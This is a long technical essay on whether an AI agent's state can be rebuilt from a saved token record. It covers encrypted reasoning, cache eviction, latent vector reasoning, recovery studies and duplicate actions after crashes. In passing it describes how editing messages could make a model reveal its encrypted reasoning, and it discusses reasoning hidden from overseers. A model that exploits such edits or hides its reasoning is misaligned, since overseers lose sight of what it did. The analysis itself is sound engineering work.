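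Such cases are common on tasks of moderate difficulty. With the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. The researchers estimated that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time. So on more than a third of the tasks, success depended on which path the agent took.

But the fact that two paths drift far apart doesn't mean that their probabilities do. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 50,000 two-way choices, and that rounding changes the probability of one option from 0.6 to 0.6001 every time. Even with the same seed, the resumed run will choose differently whenever a draw falls in the gap between those two numbers. The chance of this happening at least once is

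$$1 - 0.9999^{50{,}000} \approx 0.993,$$

so the resumed run will almost certainly leave the original path.

The effect on the odds of success is much smaller. Relative entropy is a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it adds up from step to step. Here it is about

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{0.0001^2}{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.00104.$$

Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of any outcome, including success at the task, to $\sqrt{0.00104/2} \approx 0.023$, or 2.3 percentage points. The change would come close to this limit only if nearly all the small shifts made the same outcome more likely.

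However, the limit grows in proportion to the shift. If rounding changed each probability by 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the limit would be about 23 points, which is too large to be reassuring. The mathematics shows that the path can change a lot while the odds change only a little, but someone still has to measure how much the odds change for real agents.

For short tasks, the change seems small. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 maths problems at temperature 0 under three different server loads. In the standard mode, the load changed the text of 790 solutions for one model, but only 33 final answers. For the other model, it changed the text of 484 solutions and 16 final answers. Accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points. These results may not carry over to an agent's task, which has many more steps and where the agent's choices affect what it reads next.

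### What would settle it

To test directly whether resuming hurts an agent's performance, testers could stop many agents partway through their tasks. From each stopping point, they would continue some copies from the live cache and resume others from the saved tokens, with a rebuilt cache and fresh random numbers. If both groups succeed equally often, resuming does no harm on average.

The same data would show how much depends on the path. Two continuations from a state with success probability $V$ have different outcomes with probability

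$$2V(1-V),$$

which is 48% when $V$ is 0.6 but only 2% when $V$ is 0.99. An operator whose agent is nearly certain to succeed has little reason to pay for exact continuation.

Shen and colleagues have already done much of the second part. They ran one coding agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28, so on most tasks the path made little difference to the result. They then took 47 failed runs from tasks with mixed results, rebuilt the agent's situation at many points in each run, and let it continue repeatedly with new random numbers. In all 47 runs, they found a point from which the chance of success was below 15%, with 95% confidence. The agent seldom recovered after that point because its earlier actions had already caused the failure.

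Some of those runs weren't worth resuming. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting from scratch at a point chosen from their measurements would raise expected success from 0.44 to 0.57.

They didn't compare a rebuilt cache with a live one, so their results are better evidence about chance than about rounding. That comparison would take a lot of computing but is feasible. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of two percentage points typically takes about 4,500 attempts per side, or nine runs of a 500-task benchmark. Shen and colleagues ran 15,576 continuations, more than both sides would need together.

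The testers should also record how long each continuation takes, since two groups can succeed equally often but take different amounts of time. Akewar and Ranjan compared matched pairs of recoveries, with and without an extra checkpoint, on 12 tasks. The first checkpoint in a task preserved work that had originally taken 156.5 seconds but saved only 100 seconds. A second one preserved 41.8 seconds of work but saved no measurable time. An agent that repeats a step doesn't retrace its old path, and the new path may be shorter.

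## Whether the saved transcript is the context the model had

To rebuild an agent's state from text, an operator needs the exact tokens the model processed and the same weights, but a customer of a commercial service controls neither. Some newer designs also keep information that can't be recomputed from the remaining text, so even an operator who runs the model may have to save more than tokens.

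### What the provider adds to a transcript

Providers insert a customer's messages and tool definitions into a hidden template, and the customer's settings can change the resulting prompt. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page about how Claude models reason before they answer, the API writes the thinking settings and the effort level (how much work the model should put into a response) into the prompt. An operator who saves every message but resumes the agent at a different effort level has changed the tokens the model receives.

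A saved screenshot might also turn into different tokens if the agent resumes over another type of connection. OpenAI's programming reference *WebSocket events* says that, by default, the service chooses how to compress images based on the model, the type of connection and the input. The same page describes a label that marks each of the model's messages as commentary or a final answer. If a harness saves the words but not the labels, newer models may perform worse.

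The model's reasoning is usually the largest part of the context missing from a saved transcript. OpenAI estimates that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a problem, and it never shows customers the raw text. Suppose the date-repair agent reads the failing test, uses 4,000 reasoning tokens to rule out the calendar library and the time zone, and then issues a command to open the parser. The readable transcript contains the test result and the command, but not what the agent ruled out. An agent resumed from those messages alone might well investigate the calendar library again.

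### How encrypted reasoning works

OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers carry this reasoning forward without reading it:

1. The provider's server encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the harness along with the tool call. OpenAI calls the result a reasoning item. Anthropic puts it in the signature of a "thinking block".
2. The harness may also receive a readable summary. At Anthropic a different model writes it, and many Claude models leave it out unless the customer asks for it.
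3. The harness runs the tool and sends back the result, the encrypted reasoning and the rest of the conversation.
4. The server decrypts the reasoning and puts it back into the prompt.

An operator can therefore save a complete copy of the hidden reasoning without being able to read it. The copy is useful only if the provider later accepts it, and both companies tightened their rules in 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
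|---|---|---|
| When to send it back | With tool results, and in later turns if the model should still use it | Required with tool results, recommended in later turns |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | GPT-5.6 models use it by default; older models don't | Newer models keep it; older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, use only the turn in progress |
| Models that accept it | The same family, but not a less capable member of it | The model that produced it and certain others |
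| Accounts that accept it | The same organization | For four recent models, the same account or a linked one |
| If someone edits the earlier history | From GPT-6.2 on, the API removes the reasoning | On newer models, the API may reject the request, or remove the reasoning if the customer prefers |

According to its support article *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic does this to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output without permission. A user could get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning by editing the messages before a thinking block. Anthropic now checks for such edits in every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it checks only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

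Whether another model can read a saved run's thinking blocks depends on the direction of the switch. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.1 can read thinking blocks from Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read those from Fable 5.1. Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the support article, says that a block the new model can't read never causes an error. The API leaves it out, and the model answers without it. If the operator later switches back, the original model can use the block again, as long as the harness has kept it.

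An incomplete restart can be hard to notice. An operator who moves a saved run to an unlinked account may get a normal-looking answer from a model that no longer has its earlier reasoning. With OpenAI's newest models, this can happen even within one account if the customer's software identifies the end user differently than before. Both companies list the removed reasoning in a field of the response, but the harness has to check it.

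Operators sometimes have to delete the reasoning deliberately. If they remove a password or personal data from a saved conversation, Anthropic advises them to also delete every thinking block after the first place it appears, because they can't read the blocks to check which ones repeat it.

### Saved reasoning under the wrong key

*Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) described a failure that affected users of LiteLLM, a program that distributes requests among AI services. Some users had set it up to spread OpenAI requests over several deployments with different API keys, for example in different regions of Microsoft's cloud. The first request of a conversation worked, but if LiteLLM sent the next one to a deployment belonging to another organization, the service refused it because the saved reasoning's "organization_id did not match the target organization".

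The more deployments a user had, the more often this happened. If LiteLLM had picked among them at random, a follow-up request would have gone to the wrong one half the time with two deployments and three quarters of the time with four.

LiteLLM's developers fixed the problem by labelling each piece of encrypted reasoning with the deployment that produced it. LiteLLM now sends follow-up requests to that deployment, even if this exceeds the deployment's usual rate limit. A week later, the developers extended the fix to streamed responses, which had been missing the label.

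The harness had saved the reasoning correctly, but the second organization's key couldn't decrypt it. That failure was obvious, but an operator who made the same mistake today might not notice. OpenAI's current documentation lists a change of organization among the reasons its API removes reasoning from a request.

OpenAI can also store a conversation on its own server, so the harness only has to send the ID of the last response. The operator then has no copy of the reasoning. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the API would not return the encrypted reasoning for stored responses, which made it impossible to continue some conversations after 30 days or move them to another project. Shortening a long context can also leave the customer with something unreadable. OpenAI's compaction feature replaces the earlier conversation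 with an encrypted item.

### Caches that outlive their tokens

An operator who runs an open model can save every token and avoid all these restrictions. The saved tokens are enough to rebuild the key-value cache if the server keeps an entry for every token, or if it recomputes the cache whenever it drops some text. But some systems save memory by deleting the entries for old tokens and leaving the later entries unchanged.

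A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the context consists of three tokens, A, B and C, and each starts as a single number: A = 6, B = 2 and C = 1. The first layer adds to each number the average of all the numbers up to that position, and the second layer caches the result. (A real model uses long vectors and unequal weights, but the principle is the same.) The second layer's entries are

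$$A: 6 + 6 = 12, \qquad B: 2 + \frac{6+2}{2} = 6, \qquad C: 1 + \frac{6+2+1}{3} = 4.$$

The server now deletes A and keeps the entries for B and C. If the operator saves only the remaining text and later recomputes the cache from it, B and C get different entries:

$$B: 2 + 2 = 4, \qquad C: 1 + \frac{2+1}{2} = 2.5.$$

No calculation can recover the cached entries from B and C alone. If A had been 9 instead of 6, the server would have kept 7.5 for B and 5 for C, but the remaining text would have been the same. The operator therefore has to save either the cache itself or A along with a record of when the server deleted it. The timing matters because tokens processed after the deletion could not attend to A.

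Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained models to write a block of reasoning and then a short summary of it. The server then deletes the block's cache entries but keeps the summary's entries, which it computed while the block was still visible. The researchers compared this with a version that threw away the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries so far. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, recomputing the cache lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.1% to 50.8%.

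The drop may overstate how much information was lost, because the researchers had trained the model to use entries computed with the block in view, not recomputed ones. But they also detected the missing information directly in another experiment. They put a random five-digit passcode into a block of reasoning and trained a small separate network to predict the digits from the summary's cache entries, though the summary's text was unrelated to the passcode. The network got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance. From the entries of the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone, it still got 26.7% right for one model and 23.0% for another. From the entries of a summary written before the passcode, it did no better than chance.

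The older information can hurt as well as help. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how models answer when some facts in their context have changed. In one example, the text first names Mike Mignola as the creator of a comic-book character and later replaces him with Andrew Stanton. The researchers hid the outdated records and asked about both the old facts and the new ones.

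Recomputing the later cache entries without the old records lowered accuracy on questions about the past by 20 to 41 percentage points across three models. Keeping the existing entries and only moving them to new positions hardly changed accuracy. But the recomputed cache was better for questions about the present, on which the largest model's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 95.7%. An agent resumed from the remaining text may therefore do better or worse than the original, and in either case it isn't continuing from the same state.

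In other designs, the text captures even less of the context. *AbridgeKV* (2026) compresses each block of reasoning into cache entries for special pause tokens, and those tokens don't describe the reasoning in words. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) tests a method that averages groups of deleted entries and adds the averages to the cache as new entries, so some of the cache no longer corresponds to any token. It also notes that the entries a server keeps preserve only part of the information in the entries it deletes.

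These methods seem mostly experimental. Kontonis and colleagues had to modify vLLM because they knew of no standard serving program with a built-in way to delete blocks this way. When Anthropic's older models drop earlier reasoning, the API processes the conversation as if that reasoning had never been there, so the remaining tokens still determine the cache.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model that reasons in words reduces its last vector to a single token at each step, and only that token goes in at the bottom of the network for the next step. Some researchers skip the token. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes models that feed the vector straight back in as the next input. With $L$ for the number of layers, and in the same notation as before,

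$$r_{t+1}^{(0)} = r_t^{(L)} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad r_{t+1}^{(0)} = E[x_{t+1}] + P[t+1].$$

The best-known example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that Coconut and a version of GPT-2 trained to reason in words were both 98.8% accurate on one logic test, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On another test, Coconut scored 97% and the GPT-2 version scored 77.5%.

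Translating the vectors into words for the transcript could lose information. According to *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this research, a single vector can represent several lines of reasoning at once. In *Tyler* (2026), the vectors sit among the ordinary tokens in the context but are invisible to the user, so a transcript of the visible text would omit them.

The operator also needs to save the vectors and their positions. In a model whose vectors contain 8,192 two-byte numbers, each vector takes up about 16 kB. That is far more than a token takes up, but only a twentieth of the 328 kB that each token adds to the Llama-3-70B cache. The server could rebuild the rest of the cache from the tokens and the vectors.

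The operator may not need to save the vectors. In the design that *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) studies, the model generates them deterministically, so the operator can recompute them from the tokens and the weights, given a record of where each stretch begins and how long it is. But rounding is a greater risk than with saved tokens, which are exact. Each recomputed vector is slightly off and becomes the input for the next, so errors can build up. Saving the vectors avoids this, and it is essential if the model adds random noise to them.

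This kind of reasoning, popularly called neuralese, doesn't seem to be in use outside research. The online explainer *What is neuralese?* reports that no publicly available model is known to reason this way. Outsiders can't easily check, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that AI companies disclose how much of this reasoning their models' designs allow.

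### Weights that change during a run

Every argument so far for rebuilding a state from tokens has assumed fixed weights. If a model instead learns from each token as it runs, a simple version of the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; h_{t+1}),$$

where $\ell$ measures the model's error on the text so far and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Researchers call this test-time training. The operator now has to save the current weights, plus any running averages that the update rule keeps. For a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, that would be 140 GB, though a design that changes only a small part of the network needs to save only that part.

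Saving the tokens and the current weights may not be enough if the weights changed while the agent was running. The server computed each cache entry with the weights as they were at the time. If it rebuilds the cache from the saved tokens, it will use the latest weights throughout and get different entries. So the operator must also save the cache, or keep the starting weights and repeat every update in order. Repeating the updates also requires any other data they depended on, such as other customers' conversations.

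A limited form of this is already in use. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models in the study by Zhou and colleagues, has Gated DeltaNet layers, which store information from earlier tokens in a matrix. Each new token in effect fades the matrix's old contents slightly and then applies one step of the update above. As with the running state in Qwen3.6-27B, a full token record still determines the matrix. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* considers a riskier combination, in which small networks that learn during the run help recover information from deleted cache entries. If the tokens behind those entries are gone too, the operator also has to save the networks' weights.

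A commenter on the online essay *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs* expects learning during use to have much the same effect as reasoning in vectors. Someone could still write a transcript of the model's thinking, but it "doesn't screen off earlier thinking from later thinking". That means someone with the transcript could predict the model's later thoughts better by also knowing its actual earlier thoughts. Such a transcript would fail Shalizi and Crutchfield's test for a causal state, which requires that knowing more about the past does not improve the prediction.

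### When the original model is gone

An operator with a perfect token record may still have to resume the agent on a different model, because the provider has replaced or retired the old one. The new model has other weights $\theta'$, and in general

$$p_{\theta'}(\,\cdot \mid h_t) \neq p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t),$$

so even same-distribution continuation fails from the next token onward. The new model may also divide the same text into different tokens.

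With a closed service, the new model may also get less of the context. OpenAI removes saved reasoning when a customer switches to another model family. At Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's thinking blocks, but no other model can. If both were retired and no later model could read their blocks, a run saved from either could continue only without its reasoning.

The resumed agent might still finish the task, and a stronger model might finish it better. The operator has then handed the work to a new agent with good notes, which is often all they want, but the result isn't evidence of what the old model would have done.

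In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Nobody can recompute lost weights from a transcript, so preserving them keeps it possible to resume an old run on its original model. However, Anthropic can preserve a model's weights without offering the model to customers. Resuming a run exactly would also require the old tokenizer, the prompt template and a way to decrypt the saved reasoning, which the commitment may not cover.

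### Limits of access and limits of principle

Most of these obstacles exist because the customer can't access information the provider has. The provider assembles the full prompt, decrypts the reasoning and runs the weights, so it could save a complete token record and resume the agent from it. It could also change its rules to let customers do so. That seems unlikely soon, because the rules protect providers from distillation, and Anthropic's account restrictions also protect private information in leaked transcripts.

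Deleting token A creates a different problem. No amount of access would let anyone work out the kept cache entries from B and C alone, because those entries also depend on A, and different values of A leave the same text behind. In such a system, the remaining text doesn't determine the model's state. A visible transcript doesn't determine it either if the model adds random noise to its vectors or learns from other people's conversations.

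A computer can still save state that text cannot represent. Cache entries, vectors and updated weights are all numbers in the server's memory, and the provider can copy them. Defenders of the token-record view would have to concede that tokens are not always enough, but they could still maintain that the model's own state has a complete digital record.

*LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* proposes a standard way for customers of closed services to keep their copy of a conversation consistent with the provider's. Ronacher, its author, wants customers to be able to replay a conversation from scratch if the provider deletes its copy. Until providers offer that, an operator who wants to resume a run should save every item exactly as it arrived, including the unreadable ones, and record the model, settings and account that produced them.

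## Whether an agent can recover what was not saved

If an operator has a complete token record but has lost the agent's machine, a defender of the token-record view can reply that a capable agent will notice what is missing and rebuild it. For example, if the bus agent finds that `trips` is undefined, it can read the 400 MB file again and draw another sample.

An operator can safely leave the key-value cache out of a checkpoint because the model can recompute it from the tokens using fixed equations. An agent has no such guarantee of rebuilding its machine correctly, so experiments are needed to measure how often it succeeds. Even a perfect repair meets only the standard of task recovery.

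### Fifty interrupted tasks

Wu, Chang and colleagues tested this before they built Crab, their system for selective checkpoints. They took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent using the model iFlow-ROME had solved without interruption, and injected one failure at a random point in each. They then tried three ways to recover: restoring only the chat history, restoring the history and the files but no running programs, and restarting the task from the beginning.

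They tried each method in replay and with a live model. In replay, the test software repeats the model's recorded outputs even if a command fails. A live model reads each result and decides what to do next.

| What the testers restored | Solved under replay | Solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history only | 6% | 28% |
| Chat history and files | 48% | 34% |

Restarting from the beginning preserved correctness but took longer. The median time to solve a task was 1.81 times as long as without a failure under replay, and 1.55 times as long with the live model. (A crash at a random point wastes half of a run on average, so one would expect a factor of about 1.5.)

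With only the chat history, the live model did better than the replay because it could recreate some of what was lost. The recorded commands depend on files from earlier steps. If the date-repair agent's next recorded command runs a test file that the agent wrote earlier, the replay fails on a fresh machine, but a live model can read the error and write the file again.

With the files restored, the live model did worse than simply repeating the recorded commands. In about half the tasks, repeating the remaining commands was enough, evidently because they didn't need any program that the failure had killed. A live model can choose different commands and, according to Wu, Chang and colleagues, may notice that something is missing and try to fix it in ways that move the run even further from the original. For example, an agent that finds its server gone might reinstall a package, get a newer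 version and break something that was working.

Luck can't have caused much of the drop if restarting with the live model really preserved correctness. The researchers chose tasks that the agent had solved once, and a second attempt with new random numbers can fail even without a crash. But restarting with the live model was also a second attempt, so bad luck would have lowered correctness there too.

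Fifty tasks is a small sample. The drop from 48% to 34% is seven tasks, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two groups are treated as independent, so it could be chance. The rise from 6% to 28% is eleven tasks, or about three standard errors. The results are good evidence that a live model can repair some damage, but only weak evidence that its repairs can make things worse. In both live conditions, the agent failed about two thirds or more of the tasks it had previously solved.

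### The main evaluation

In their main evaluation, Wu, Chang and colleagues tested three agents on 100 tasks each, again choosing tasks that the agent had solved without a failure. They crashed the sandbox once per task, at a random point.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Chat history only | History and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
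| iFlow-cli, iFlow-ROME | Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.7 | SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Restarting and saving everything after every turn also reached 100%.

These were all replays, so no model had a chance to repair anything. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the recorded commands for the first row, but the 13% measures how often the remaining commands could succeed without what the crash had destroyed, not how well the model copes with a lost machine.

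Restoring the files was enough on SWE-bench because its tests check only the final change to the code, and its tasks rarely leave programs running. Terminal-Bench tests check the whole sandbox. Even there, few turns start, stop or change a long-running program: the researchers found such changes in 4.8% of the iFlow-cli turns they labelled by hand. But that was 99 turns in 100 tasks, or about one per task, and every later turn may depend on the program.

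These tests simulated the loss of the sandbox. If only the model's server or a harness outside the sandbox fails, the files and programs are still there, so the low success rates don't apply. An operator whose model provider is down for an hour can usually reconnect the agent to the same machine. The Claude Code and iFlow-cli harnesses ran inside the sandbox in these tests, so a sandbox crash stopped them too.

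### Whether stronger models do better

No one seems to have published a repeat of the live test with one of the strongest models of late 2026. The test used iFlow-ROME, which was not among the strongest models even when the test appeared in April. A stronger model might recover many more tasks.

Wu, Chang and colleagues describe two Terminal-Bench runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 damaged a machine through its own mistakes and then repaired it. In one, the agent had to start a virtual machine. It spent 31% of its time and half its tokens undoing earlier steps, including about three minutes on a stuck process that it couldn't kill and that blocked a port it needed. It still finished the task. The researchers picked these runs because so much of the work went into repairs, so the runs give an idea of how much work repairs can take but not how often they succeed.

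Better evidence for the reply comes from Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, who had AI agents rebuild people's workspaces from records of their sessions with coding agents. They started from 20,000 anonymised records from June and July 2026 and ended up with 129 tasks for a benchmark. For each one, they wanted the files and installed software as they were before the session began:

1. Recovery agents restore any file contents that appear in the record. They fill the gaps by inference or from public sources, and undo the changes made during the session.
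2. The software repeats the recorded tool calls in the rebuilt workspace. Another agent compares each result with the recorded one and gives it a score $m_t$ between 0 and 1.
3. The recovery agents use low scores to find missing files or packages, fix them and repeat the calls, until the differences are gone or the budget runs out.
4. People check the result.

Human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the workspaces, and the average score was 0.9175. This is far better than the live results with iFlow-ROME, but the job was easier in some ways. The recovery agents could compare every result with a known answer and try again, which a resumed agent can do only for steps already in its record. They also rebuilt the start of a session rather than a point in the middle, when the agent may have left programs running.

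Nobody had a copy of the original workspaces, so the score doesn't reflect mistakes in anything the record didn't show. If the original agent read only the first 20 lines of a file, a recovery agent could invent the other 300 without losing any points. The average can also hide serious failures. If eight results out of 100 were useless and the rest were perfect, it would still be 0.92. Shi and colleagues showed that agents can often build a workspace in which the old commands work, but it may differ from the one the user had.

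A system can also rebuild lost state without using the model. When a technical fault interrupts an otherwise good run, the system in *MindForge* (2026) creates a fresh sandbox and repeats the recorded tool calls in their original order, up to the last turn with a complete record. The agent then continues from the first unfinished turn. This works only if the commands have the same effects when repeated. The bus agent's random sampling would not meet that condition.

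### When the old transcript misleads the agent

An agent must notice that something is missing before it can rebuild it, but its token record may make everything appear intact. Guo and colleagues point out that restoring an environment can leave the history describing effects that no longer exist. Keeping this history can mislead the agent, but deleting it removes the evidence of what failed before. Their system, Planarian, keeps the history and adds a description of the restored environment.

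*Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code, in which a lead agent can divide work among teammates. The teammates are processes that end when the session does. If a user resumes the session, the lead agent may try to message teammates that no longer exist.

The bus agent would soon notice the loss of `trips`, but other losses cause no error. Suppose the agent had also set its Python session to local time, but the new session uses universal time. The code that averages delays by hour still runs, but the morning rush appears at the wrong hour. The agent could catch this by checking the time zone, though it has no particular reason to.

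Some losses are permanent even if the agent notices them. If it had deleted the 400 MB file after loading it, and the city no longer offered the file for download, the agent couldn't recover the data through inspection. *StateM* (2026) describes a system that records each phase of an agent's work and its unfinished checks, so that a restarted agent can look them up. The system can't reconstruct work that nobody saved or restore hidden model context.

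### Files without a transcript

The opposite test saves the files and discards the transcript. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped an agent running Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points across 75 software tasks. A second agent, running Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B or Devstral Small 2, then took over the same repository. It received the original request, either alone or with a full record of what the first agent had done or notes on it.

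With only the repository and the request, the three models solved 46%, 43% and 34% of the tasks. Adding the full record raised these rates by 6 to 15 percentage points. It also cut the median number of actions and tool results by 57–59%, because the second agent didn't have to rediscover what the first had tried. The record made the opening prompt about twelve times as long, but total prompt tokens still fell by half or more.

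The success rates look high partly because the first agent had already solved the task at 61 of the 181 points, so the second only had to avoid breaking the solution. At the 110 points where the task still needed finishing, agents with only the repository solved it 14% to 24% of the time. With the most helpful form of record for each model, they solved it 24% to 28% of the time.

The transcript helped most when the first agent had seen a test fail and had just edited the code in response. The files contain the edit, but they don't show which test failed or why the agent changed that line. On tasks like these, the transcript seems to save a lot of work and let a few runs succeed that would otherwise fail, while the files alone are often enough for a fresh attempt. The models were fairly small, and a stronger one might depend less on the transcript.

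### How often a checkpoint leaves something out

In their security study of rollback, Wu, Li and colleagues counted how often the five kinds of failure they defined occur in practice. They ran 347 tasks from Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, another set of agent tests, on each of five systems, using DeepSeek-v4 as the model. The table gives the number of runs with each failure, out of 347 per system.

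| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent internal state | Outside world no longer matches | Divergent replay | Unrecorded outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All 1,735 runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

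Without E2B, whose full snapshots had neither missing nor inconsistent internal state, the share of runs with missing state rises from 67.2% to 84%.

The researchers first ran each task to the end. An AI analyser then marked the parts of the state that, if changed, could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Next, the researchers restored one random checkpoint with the system's own recovery feature. They classified a case as missing internal state if a marked part was outside the checkpoint and its version was different after the restore. When they checked the results by hand, 96.6% of the cases classified as missing state had been classified correctly.

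A count in this column means that something potentially important was wrong after the restore. The task may still have succeeded, because the agent could have noticed and repaired the problem or never needed the part that was wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues describe their findings as hazards whose consequences depend on the application and on whether someone tries to exploit them.

To test for divergent replay, the researchers repeated the steps after the checkpoint three times, with the restored state and relevant outside conditions unchanged. They counted a run as divergent if an important result differed in any replay. Much of this divergence is due to ordinary sampling, and three replays are more likely to reveal a difference than one. For E2B, 175 of 347 runs diverged at least once, so the chance of divergence in a single replay could have been from 17% to 50%. The researchers found more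 divergence when the saved state left the next step, the success conditions or environment details unclear, which suggests that more precise notes would help a resumed agent stay closer to what it did before.

The five systems save at different times, so the figures aren't a ranking. CrewAI, for example, had no mismatches with the outside world because it saved its checkpoints at the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything that could go out of date.

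An agent can't use its old context to rebuild a machine if the context is lost too, and many operators don't save even the transcript reliably. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph. Of the 265 that needed to keep conversations or other state between requests, 37.4% would lose it if the program restarted, and 41.5% would lose it if the hosting platform replaced the container, as it does in a routine update. The researchers got these figures by reading the code and settings. They also caused restarts and similar events on 12 of the systems, and 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred.

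Users' accounts are also discouraging. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected public reports about recovery in 38 agent products. In 27 reports about resuming from a checkpoint, the run recovered fully once, partly 13 times and not at all 13 times. These counts don't give a failure rate, because people mostly write such reports when something breaks. Outcomes were better in the 25 reports about saved logs, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures, because operators could use the log to work out what had gone wrong and repair it.

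### Working so that little is left unsaved

An agent has less to rebuild if it keeps everything important in files as it works. TenonAgent, the system that shuts down idle sandboxes to free memory, depends on this because it never saves running programs. *TenonAgent* sets four conditions for shutting down a sandbox between two actions:

- The controller, which runs outside the sandbox, holds the conversation and the record of progress.
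- Each action runs as a new process, and no later action needs a background program, open connection, shell session or interpreter memory left by an earlier one.
- All files that later actions need are in designated folders, and a standard base image can supply the rest of the machine.
- The last action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the outcome.

Fixed checks, rather than a language model, determine whether a sandbox can be destroyed. If it can, the controller stops sending new actions, copies the designated folders to durable storage and saves a recovery record that links them to the right conversation and base image. It destroys the sandbox only after completing these steps.

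TenonAgent leaves the sandbox running if a task breaks any of the conditions or if something goes wrong before the recovery record is safely stored. It may slow that sandbox down when memory is short, but it won't shut it down. Once TenonAgent has destroyed a sandbox, it can't return to the original. If rebuilding fails, the controller blocks the agent and tries again from the saved record, so the agent never continues on a machine known to be incomplete.

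The developers tested this with live agents using two Qwen3.8 models. On SWE-bench, 93.4% of the points between actions met the conditions, and on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, all of them did. A set of runs averaged about 397 shutdowns on SWE-bench, each adding about 2 seconds, and 124 on ScienceAgentBench, each adding about 4 seconds. Across five repetitions, the agents were about as accurate as when their sandboxes stayed up. The developers didn't test on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks rely more on running programs.

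The bus agent breaks the second condition because it keeps `trips` in a Python session. It could instead write the 200,000 sampled rows to a file in a designated folder, load them at the start of each command, and draw its charts as image files without a server. Each command would take a little longer, but after a shutdown the agent would have the same rows, so its probabilities would be the same as before if nothing outside had changed. If it drew a new sample instead, it could at best finish the task.

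*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a test of whether an agent works this way. The operator stops the process partway through a job, deletes nothing, and checks whether a replacement can tell from the saved files which work is done, which is pending, and which effects on outside systems are uncertain. To test whether the job would survive the loss of the machine, the operator also has to delete the sandbox.

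## Whether actions already taken in the world can be tied to the record

Suppose the forty laptops have arrived and the laptop agent has to pay the supplier €36,000. At 10:00 the harness saves a checkpoint. At 10:01 the agent calls the bank's payment tool, and the harness crashes before a receipt enters the agent's context. The saved record is the same whether the bank made the payment or the harness crashed before the request left the machine.

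Unlike a price that changed over the weekend, the missing fact here is something the agent itself did. Thinking harder won't recover it. An agent that has only the saved record must behave the same way in both cases. If it pays again with probability $r$, its chances of making a mistake are

$$P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{already paid}) = r, \qquad P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{not paid}) = 1 - r.$$

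The two always add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other. To do better, it needs information that the harness recorded before the crash or that the bank can supply afterwards.

### Why changing the order doesn't help

The harness has to send the payment and save a note recording it. If it sends the payment first, a crash between the two steps leaves no note, and the resumed agent may pay again. If it saves the note first, a crash leaves a note about a payment that was never sent, and the supplier goes unpaid.

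In their security study of rollback, Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. They tested both recording an action before taking it and recording it afterward. They stopped each workflow between the two steps and resumed it from its latest checkpoint. They counted a run as a failure if it repeated an action or skipped one that had never happened.

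| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

The test put every stop at the worst possible moment, so these figures don't show how often such accidents happen. If a run lasts an hour, crashes once at a random moment and spends two seconds waiting for the bank, the chance that the crash falls in those two seconds is about 0.06%. The real chance is probably higher, because a slow reply from the bank can itself cause the crash.

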